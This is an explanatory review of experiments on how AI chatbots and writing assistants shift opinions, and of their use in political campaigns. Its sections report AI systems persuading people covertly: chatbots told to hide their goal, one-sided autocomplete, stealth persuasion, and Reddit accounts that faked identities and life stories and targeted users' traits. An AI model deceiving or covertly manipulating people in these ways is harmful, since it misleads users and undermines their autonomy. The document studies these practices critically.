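The two studies found different results for need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Jones and colleagues found that AI's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, though this result was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Carrillo and colleagues found that people who scored higher reported more change. Both could be right, because under the elaboration likelihood model, people who think hard should reject weak arguments and accept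 strong ones, and the advisor in the reasoning experiments often had to defend a wrong answer. People who enjoy thinking may also be more willing to say that a conversation changed their view.

### Telling people that it is an AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. In the last week of July 2026, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested whether such a disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. In their experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it using facts and evidence. The survey described the conversation as outreach from a campaign.

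Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but three groups saw different disclosures. The group that saw none shifted their attitudes 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position. The group that saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it shifted 13.1 points. The third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which stated the position it would argue for and its method, and told it to hide its goal. That group shifted 6.3 points.

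Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test because a nonsignificant result would not have shown that the label made no difference. They chose a margin of 3.7 points before collecting the data, then checked whether the results ruled out a larger effect in either direction. They estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies inside the margin, so the label was practically equivalent to no label, though it could still have reduced persuasion by a point or two.

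The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to one. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label thought they had seen one. The experiment therefore shows that a label adds little in a chat window, but it didn't test labels in settings where people are unsure who wrote something.

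In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested authorship labels on static messages. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read an argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. Without a label, 39% of readers thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Most readers who saw a label believed it.

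Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −2.9 to 0.8), and no less with the AI label than with no label. Party, education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI made no clear difference. Older readers, however, responded less favorably to the AI label than to the human one. Both labels mentioned expertise, so a plain "written by AI" label might have a different effect.

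In an earlier experiment, described in the review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. But these were ratings of the arguments, not changes in people's own views.

Labels also seem to matter little in conversations about conspiracy theories. Boissin and colleagues found that an AI was about as persuasive when people thought they were talking to a human as when they knew it was an AI.

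### Do people bother to argue with a machine?

Knowing that they are talking to an AI might even make people easier to persuade. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Their partner was always a language model that argued against their view, but some believed it was another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

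Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to persuade an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. Someone who doesn't defend their view may also think of fewer reasons to keep it.

This is hard to reconcile with Boissin and colleagues' result, since both studies used live conversations. The subject may explain the difference, because people who believe a conspiracy theory may defend it against anyone, while few people care enough about exercise times to argue with a machine. The studies of labeled messages could not have shown this effect, because readers had no chance to reply.

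In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisors and told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor". Of those who got GPT-5, 94% identified it as an AI. It still did better than the humans from the start, winning over 83% of the people who had disagreed with it in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisors. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans', so its advantage may have had nothing to do with people thinking it was an AI. But recognizing the AI didn't stop people from following its advice.

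### A biased or foreign AI

People are harder to persuade when they think an AI favors the other side. Before some of the conversations about economics, DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

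Without a message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message it fell by 0.86 points, so the message reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The message also lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. Its effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between people with more and less trust in AI.

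The transcripts suggest why. People who had seen the strongest message wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. The reverse happened in Tomaino's experiments. Both results suggest that AI persuades less when people argue back, although neither set of experiments randomly assigned how much people argued.

A chatbot's national origin seems to matter less. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced the same GPT-4o chatbot to 403 Americans as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Participants trusted the Chinese version's intentions less but considered it equally capable. On average, their attitudes moved about 10 points toward the chatbot's position, with no significant difference between the two versions. People who scored high on collective narcissism, a defensive belief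 in the greatness of one's own group, moved somewhat less, whichever country the chatbot supposedly came from.

This study also used an equivalence test, but with a much wider margin. It ruled out only differences larger than roughly 5 points, nearly half of the total change. If the Chinese label had reduced persuasion by 28%, as the claim of partisan bias did, the difference would have been about 3 points, which the study could easily have missed.

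### Warning people about persuasion

Disclosing the chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw this disclosure reported more counterarguing and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also sent slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so early exits don't explain the drop in persuasion. These results fit the persuasion knowledge model, in which people respond differently to a message once they recognize its purpose.

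The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its goal may be more alarming than learning only that it has one. Participants also had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas a voter at home could stop after reading the disclosure.

Orchinik and Rand tested a simpler warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasize one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. Then either GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy or Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 other political topics.

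The warnings reduced attitude change by an average of 48% across topics (95% interval 37% to 60%). They did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. Telling some participants in the second experiment which side the model would take had no clear additional effect.

The warnings clearly helped, but the 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. The warnings reduced attitude change by 2.1 points, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which would make the reduction only about a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

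Warnings may also work less well outside politics. They did not clearly reduce the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts* or on people's choices in Salvi and colleagues' online bookshop. Learning that an AI is one-sided may matter more on political questions, where people expect good arguments on the other side.

Resistance to persuasion is also useful only when the AI is misleading. In the conversations about economic misconceptions, ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful, and the claims that it was biased made its corrections less effective. A campaign that wants people to ignore accurate information could make the same claims.

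Jones and colleagues found that feedback about an AI's past accuracy can make people more selective. In one experiment, participants had four conversations with an advisor that was either always right or always wrong. In a fifth conversation, the advisor argued against an answer they had given confidently and correctly.

| Did people see the correct answers after each conversation? | Advisor previously always right: share who gave up their correct answer | Advisor previously always wrong: share who gave up their correct answer |
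|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad advisor. People who didn't see them followed both advisors at rates that did not differ significantly, even after four conversations full of errors. But feedback also left people vulnerable when a normally reliable advisor was wrong, and two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer. Outside an experiment, people often never find out whether an AI's advice was right.

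### The cost to campaigns

A campaign that openly uses AI may lose goodwill even if its arguments persuade people. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain to name a political issue they cared about. Each person read about a campaign on the opposing side of that issue that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a human or an AI, and whether it was meant to inform or persuade.

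The table shows how the average answers changed on scales from 1 to 7.

| Judgment | Persuading instead of informing (US, UK) | AI instead of a human (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (could be chance), −0.23 | +0.02, −0.03 (both could be chance) |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87, +0.79 | +0.19, +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50, −0.57 | −0.58, −0.55 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42, +0.56 | +0.38, +0.50 |
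| Negative view of the organization | +0.38, +0.40 | +0.55, +0.48 |

Persuasive intent mainly made people feel that someone was threatening their freedom to hold their own opinion, while the use of AI did more damage to their view of the organization. The researchers found no sign that the combination was especially unpopular, although they had expected it to be. In Britain, using AI did less additional harm on several measures when the campaign was already trying to persuade. In both countries, using AI did more damage among people who considered AI risky.

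Participants only imagined these conversations, and their willingness to take part did not depend on whether they would talk to an AI. In the later experiment with a real chatbot, the AI label did not make people judge the campaign more harshly, but disclosing the chatbot's instructions made the campaign's methods seem less acceptable and increased support for penalties against the campaign. People in that experiment knew they were talking to an AI even without a label, so the label could add little to any disapproval they already felt.

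A campaign that explains what its chatbot is for could therefore lose both persuasive power and public goodwill. This risk is smaller if people never realize that an AI is involved, as with the undisclosed AI accounts that researchers ran on Reddit.

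## Can AI shift opinions without people noticing?

AI can shift people's opinions without their noticing, at least when it suggests words to them as they write. Randomized experiments have shown this with writing assistants that researchers designed to be one-sided. Whether ordinary chatbots also do this is less clear, because many people say afterwards that a conversation changed their views. The best-known covert experiment, on Reddit, provides little evidence of how far anyone's opinion moved.

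### One-sided writing assistants

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant that worked like email autocomplete. When they stopped typing for about a second and a half, it continued their sentence in gray text, which they could accept word by word.

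The suggestions came from GPT-3. For half of these people, it had hidden instructions to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad. One instruction at the start wasn't enough, because the suggestions tended to agree with writers who argued strongly for the other side. The team therefore repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

Independent judges labeled the opinion in each sentence. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the view it promoted. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinions about as much in the other direction (0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the favorable one).

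Convenience explains only part of the assistants' effect on the essays. People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only about 12% whole from the assistant. The effect was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

The table shows how many people noticed.

| | Assistant agreed with the writer | Assistant disagreed with the writer |
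|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | About 20% |

The division into columns is rough, because the team asked people about their earlier views only after the task, and the assistant had slightly affected those answers too. Most people didn't notice the assistant's slant or its influence on them. Only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the results.

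### Warnings that did not help

Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. A Cornell University team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, including several of the same researchers, later tested more divisive topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

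In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. AI suggestions that favored the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help, and their opinions shifted less.

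In the second experiment, the team measured 1,097 participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who saw GPT-4's suggestions moved toward the position the suggestions favored, while the control group's opinions did not change.

The team told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," team member Mor Naaman said, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. But the experiment divided about 1,100 people among several groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

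Warnings did weaken chatbots' effect on political attitudes in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. They may work better against chatbots than against writing assistants because people can discount what a chatbot tells them, whereas someone who has just written an essay with an assistant would have to discount their own words. No experiment has tested this explanation. The Cornell team measured only short-term changes, so we also don't know how long a writing assistant's effect lasts.

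### How writing a view can lead to holding it

Suppose a woman with no firm opinion on standardized tests accepts a suggestion that they help talented students from poor schools stand out (an invented example). Psychologists have proposed several reasons why she might then come to support the tests:

- **Self-perception.** She infers her opinion from what she has written, much as she might infer someone else's.
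- **Cognitive dissonance.** Having written something she doesn't believe makes her uncomfortable, so she brings her opinion into line with the essay.
- **Biased scanning.** Writing in favor of the tests brings favorable arguments to mind, and these are the ones she remembers when she answers the survey.

The Cornell experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. They do suggest that new information doesn't fully explain the effect, because the list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, essays also favored the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas one would expect good arguments to persuade people gradually. However, the suggestions kept appearing while people were deciding what to write, so people may have paid more attention to the arguments in them than to those in a list.

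Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a one-sided AI assistant, replaying each person's writing session as they talked. Many had stopped asking themselves what they thought and started asking whether they agreed with the latest suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted points about fake news, harassment and mental health because the suggestions "weren't wrong". People felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

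Bhat and colleagues also analyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The median person with an assistant took a quarter of their words from it but finished only 10% sooner than the median person without one, probably because reading suggestions takes time. The topics of addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the essays written with it.

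People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times higher odds of writing about it than people who saw none, and 1.65 times higher odds of writing about it in their own words. The second result may explain how the assistant could influence people who accepted none of its suggestions. Both figures partly reflect people's influence on the assistant, which continued whatever they had started to write. In the more reliable comparison, between randomly assigned groups, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did.

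### When nobody asks the model to persuade

Most people who use a chatbot want information or advice, and nobody has told the model to change their minds. Poungpeth and colleagues studied this kind of use and found a persuasive technique in nearly every reply. They took questions from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and had five models answer simulated users. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the replies for 40 techniques.

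The most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 69% of the models' replies, followed by framing, or presenting something in a particular light (34%). Of 372 popular human comments on the same posts, 63% contained at least one technique and 23% used logical appeal. The models' style changed with the subject. For example, more than half of their replies about mental health contained encouragement.

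These counts are weak evidence of influence, because almost any useful answer gives a reason for something and therefore contains a technique. The users were also simulated, so the study could not measure whether the replies changed anyone's opinion. But the models did behave differently when told to persuade, and the share of replies that invited the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%.

### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

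*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared how ordinary chatbot conversations and deliberative polls affect real people's opinions. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material about a policy, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree with each other. Organizers ask for the participants' opinions before and after.

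The team took 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and chatbot design from four American polls. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a set of proposals with the model, and the rest talked about travel. In the policy conversations, the team's only instruction to the models was not to reveal their name or company.

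The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, people's answers differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the political proposals and 1.30 points for the proposals about chatbots. These figures count movement in either direction, so they don't measure persuasion. If half the participants moved up a point and half moved down a point, the average change would be 1 point, but the average opinion would stay the same. Some of the movement may also be unrelated to the conversations, because people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

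Changes in average opinion on the proposals were positively associated with those in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), but the team found none among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues see this as a sign that the models' influence is broadly beneficial, since people in deliberative polls hear from several sides.

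The result is reassuring but does not show that people heard a balanced case. A chatbot and a poll's briefing material might move opinion in the same direction because both present the best-known arguments. A chatbot could also shift opinion in line with the polls on most proposals and still mislead people about a few.

The polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the gap after the chatbot conversations was practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

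About 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views, so many noticed an effect. The survey doesn't show whether they would have noticed a slant, because its questions covered whether the replies were accurate, compelling and enjoyable, but not whether they were one-sided.

### Chatbots with a political slant

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested chatbots with a deliberate slant. Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without being told which they had. The slanted models influenced people's opinions and decisions whether or not the slant matched their own politics. One experiment used unfamiliar topics, on which people had few existing opinions.

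People can sometimes detect an undisclosed slant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) found that most participants correctly recognized whether a fact-checking chatbot leaned left or right. People may notice a slant more easily in a chatbot's answers than in suggestions for completing their own sentences. The questions also differed, and rating a chatbot's politics may make people think harder about bias than rating whether suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Noticing a slant could offer some protection, because people who had heard that ChatGPT favored the other party were harder to persuade.

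### The covert experiment on ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich went further and hid the fact that an AI was involved at all. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their accounts posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where users award a delta to a comment that changes their view. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe three conditions:

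- **Generic.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies without tailoring them to the person.
- **Personalization.** The same models wrote the replies, using guesses about the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Other language models made these guesses from the person's past posts.
- **Community Aligned.** A version of GPT-4o wrote the replies after the team had fine-tuned it on comments that had earned deltas.

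For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, a language model compared them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. The British experiments also chose among several replies, but used a reward model trained on measured changes in opinion. Language models are poor at predicting which replies will persuade this forum's users, so the tournament may have done little to make the replies more persuasive.

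Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, according to Jaidka and Ahmed.

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26. Users objected that they had not consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI, and that the accounts had invented professions and traumatic experiences. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The accounts are now banned, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team's draft paper is no longer public.

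### Why the result carries little weight

A delta does not show how far someone's view moved, since both a small concession and a complete reversal can receive one. Some users may award a delta out of courtesy because they invited others to challenge them. Others may change their minds without awarding one, or never read the comment. The study also did not measure opinions beforehand or include a control group, so the deltas cannot show what people would have thought without the AI's comment.

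Comparing the accounts' deltas with those of human users would not be a fair test either, because nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters. Tan and colleagues found that early replies earn more deltas, so timing alone could create a large gap. The AI's comments also had a median length of 226 words, while ordinary users can post a quick remark without trying hard to persuade anyone.

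The comment archive does not show which model or condition produced each comment, so outside researchers cannot use it to compare the three conditions. Some users also questioned whether the accounts had been arguing with humans or with other bots. AI may well persuade better than the average Reddit user, given its results against champion debaters, but this experiment adds little evidence that it does.

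### What the hidden accounts wrote

The archive is more useful for studying what the accounts wrote. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. In 46% of the comments, the account referred to characteristics of the other person, such as age, religion or politics. In 43%, the account claimed an identity for itself. At least one of these occurred in 67% of the comments, and both occurred in about 22%.

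The figure for targeting is probably too high. The published examples of targeting include one comment that only mentions teenagers and another about Americans and Europeans, and neither necessarily describes the person who wrote the post.

Almost all the comments (93%) disagreed with or corrected the other person, but 73% also conceded something. Three-quarters appealed to an outside source, such as a law or a study, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model does not have. In earlier studies of the forum, most human comments made no claim to authority. Those studies covered different discussions, so the difference may be partly due to the topics.

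Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which of these features led users to award deltas. If the invented experiences helped, the accounts succeeded partly because of false life stories, which a chatbot that admits to being an AI could not use in the same way.

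## Do results from paid studies carry over to campaigns and daily life?

AI conversations probably persuade people outside paid studies too, but campaigns have trouble getting people to take part in them. When a chatbot discussed politics only if the topic came up naturally, eight weeks of use hardly changed people's views. There is no good evidence that AI persuasion has swung an election, though a modest effect could easily have gone undetected in the available data.

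### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Researchers pay people to sit down with a chatbot. A campaign has to find its own audience, so its influence depends on four numbers:

influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that remains

An American campaign might text a million voters a month before an election and have a chatbot answer anyone who replies. One campaign in the 2026 midterms reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its AI texts, according to the essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli 2026). We can assume an effect of 1.5 percentage points per conversation, about the most that chatbots achieved on stated votes in the American election experiment. We can also assume that 36% of the effect remains after a month, the lower of the two shares that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for conversations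 about policy.

| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | – | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Change their vote | 1.5% | 255 |
| Still have the new preference on election day | 36% | 92 |

The campaign gains 92 votes, or about 0.009% of the people it texted. If the effect were 5 percentage points, closer to the Canadian and Polish results, it would gain 306 votes.

Even these figures may be too high, because they are calculated as if every reply led to a full conversation, and some people will reply only to ask the campaign to stop. A campaign that texted people in the final week, however, would lose less of the effect before election day.

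Because the four numbers are multiplied together, doubling the reply rate has the same effect as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness, and the reply rate has much more room to grow. But the extra people who reply may be harder to persuade than study participants, who signed up to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations may respond differently.

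### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

Joshua Kalla, who worked on the doorstep experiments, tested a different route to voters: a chatbot that people already use for other things. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered field experiment:

- **Stealth persuasion.** For eight weeks, people had a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. It did not reveal that it was trying to persuade them.
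- **Ordinary chatbot.** People had an unmodified chatbot.
- **One overt conversation.** People had the unmodified chatbot, then a single openly persuasive conversation.

Stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The stealth effect may be indistinguishable from zero. If the groups were equally large and earlier attitudes predicted later ones as well as in the sample-size example, the margin of error would be about 0.05 in either direction. Even at the top of that range, the stealth effect would be less than a quarter of the overt conversation's effect.

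People like those in the stealth group changed their views a great deal once they had an overt conversation about the policy, so the stealth group's result is unlikely to reflect unusually stubborn participants or a policy that was unusually hard to argue about. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

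An average as small as 0.034 could mean that one user in ten brought up the policy and each of them moved by 0.34, in which case the arguments worked well but reached few people. It could also mean that everyone brought it up and moved by 0.034, so the arguments were weak, perhaps because a chatbot that hides its aim has to make fewer of them. The first possibility would be more worrying, because such a chatbot could then have a large effect on subjects that people discuss every day.

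The experiment did not test a chatbot that raises the subject itself, or one that slants its answers when people ask whom to vote for. It also covered only one economic policy per person, while a company controlling a popular chatbot could slant its answers on many subjects for years. The one-sided writing assistants shifted opinions covertly, but the researchers had told people what to write about, so the subject was certain to come up.

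### The price of a conversation

In their 2025 framework, Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost a campaign to get people into conversations. They had found that a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points, with about 5 points remaining a month later. They then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot.

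| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Estimated cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with an offer of $1 for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | $100 |

If a conversation persuades one person in 20, each persuaded person costs as much as 20 conversations. For the video, the team assumed that a real advertisement would have 1% of the effect measured in the survey, or 0.05 percentage points. It would then persuade one viewer in 2,000, so at five cents a view, each persuaded person would cost $100.

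The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep its full effect outside the study, while the video would keep only 1% of its effect on YouTube. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they had asked. The median estimate was 14% and the highest was 60%. At the median, the video would persuade about one viewer in 143, at about $7 per person persuaded.

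Chatbots may also lose some of their effect outside a survey. In the team's transcripts, people recruited through Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. Newer models have done better than a campaign-style video, but even a chatbot twice as persuasive would cost $24 to $37 per person. These estimates count people who support a policy a month later, which is not the same as winning their votes.

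Another problem is getting enough people to talk to the chatbot. The paid advertisement on Meta reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, an advertisement shown to 130 million Americans would lead to about 1.1 million conversations, which would persuade 57,000 people. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500.

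The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a broader version of this argument. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. In the contest with champion debaters, for example, AI was a little over one and a half times as persuasive as the debaters, so a debater with twice the AI's audience would have changed more minds in total.

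AI can improve the quality of conversations and also increase their number, since one system can talk to thousands of people at once. This helps a campaign when more voters are willing to talk than its volunteers can reach, but not when voters ignore its messages.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

In 2026, American campaigns had AI-made advertisements and chatbots that could converse by text. They spent at least $187 million on the advertisements, according to Tadepalli, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements weren't very effective.

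AI texting by campaigns was newer. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reported in July that a person almost always wrote the first message and the AI took over when a voter replied. The texting company Convos had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number.

Marty Santalucia of another company, Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those people exchange ten or more texts. That response rate is several times the 1.7% Tadepalli cites, but the two may have counted replies differently or texted different kinds of voters, and Santalucia was describing a product his company sells. The company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, roughly one per 100 texts. If 5% to 10% of voters did reply, the worked example would give 270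 to 540 votes per million people.

Many of these conversations weren't mainly attempts to persuade. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. One candidate who used them, West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, wanted voters to feel heard. Reply rates and message counts can't show whether the conversations changed any votes. A campaign could find out by randomly choosing which voters to text and later surveying both groups, including people who never replied.

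### Influence operations with few readers

Governments and their contractors have also used AI to post propaganda under false identities. OpenAI's first report on such operations, from 2024, covered five. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

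This is good evidence that fluent text alone does not attract an audience. It is weaker evidence of how persuasive the posts were to people who read them. The report also covered only operations that OpenAI had caught, and those used models that are now old. An operation that attracted real followers might be harder to detect, or might use an open model that no company monitors.

Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind. But people who recognize an account as fake are poor judges of how it affects people who don't.

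### Does the missing effect mean that the studies are wrong?

Tadepalli argues from politics and social media that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. He reasons that if AI were extremely persuasive, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it successfully, and the results would be visible. Republicans paid for most of the AI-made advertising, so by this reasoning they should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He attributes the difference to studies testing "easy-mode persuasion", in which people volunteer their attention, hold their views loosely and trust the AI by default.

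In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI persuades people and that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory. But he expects its influence to be limited for the foreseeable future because it is hard to get people's attention and to shift views they already hold. The same obstacles would limit beneficial uses, such as helping people quit smoking.

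The polls are weak evidence for Tadepalli's conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that AI advertising helped Republicans by half a point while other factors the polls missed hurt them by four and a half. The polls would still have underestimated Democrats by four points. Also, persuasion early in the campaign would have shown up in the polls, so it would not have produced a surprise on election day.

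The studies also don't predict that AI-made advertisements would win many votes. In the early experiments, static messages written by AI were about as persuasive as those written by people, so a campaign that switches to AI-made advertisements should expect to save money but not to do better than its polls. The large effects came from conversations, and in the worked example these would have added few votes even if they had worked as well as in the studies. An effect of 92 or even 540 votes per million people would be too small to detect given a polling error of four points.

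Campaigns also used conversational AI very little. Vector Political's 2.5 million texts are a tiny part of the billions that campaigns send in each election cycle. But this low use needs explaining, because campaigns in close races have every reason to adopt something that works. Early trials may have disappointed them, or they may have feared a backlash. Santalucia told NPR that clients were reluctant to go public, partly because nobody knew how voters would react.

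Where people pay attention, AI seems to have some effect outside paid studies. The retailer's chatbot increased sales in a field experiment, and the Chinese vaccine chatbot increased bookings, though reminders may explain part of that increase. On ChangeMyView, the hidden AI accounts earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The deltas are weak evidence, but all three cases fit Simon's view better than the view that results from paid studies don't carry over at all. Kalla's field experiment does too, because a single conversation had a large effect, while waiting weeks for the subject to come up had almost none.

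Simon's forecast is less certain because people increasingly bring political questions to chatbots themselves. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) calls chatbots an increasingly important source of political information. It adds that ChatGPT may remember where someone works and take that into account when they ask whom to vote for. A voter who asks such a question is already paying attention to the chatbot, and campaigns struggle to get that attention by text.

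Campaigns don't control chatbots' answers, but they are trying to influence them. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, which encourages liberal-leaning candidates, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines has a stake in that claim because he leads a team that built a system for this purpose. Better information about a candidate in a chatbot's answer is also much less than the one-sided conversations in the experiments. The company that runs the chatbot could produce such conversations by changing the chatbot's instructions, without having to text anyone.
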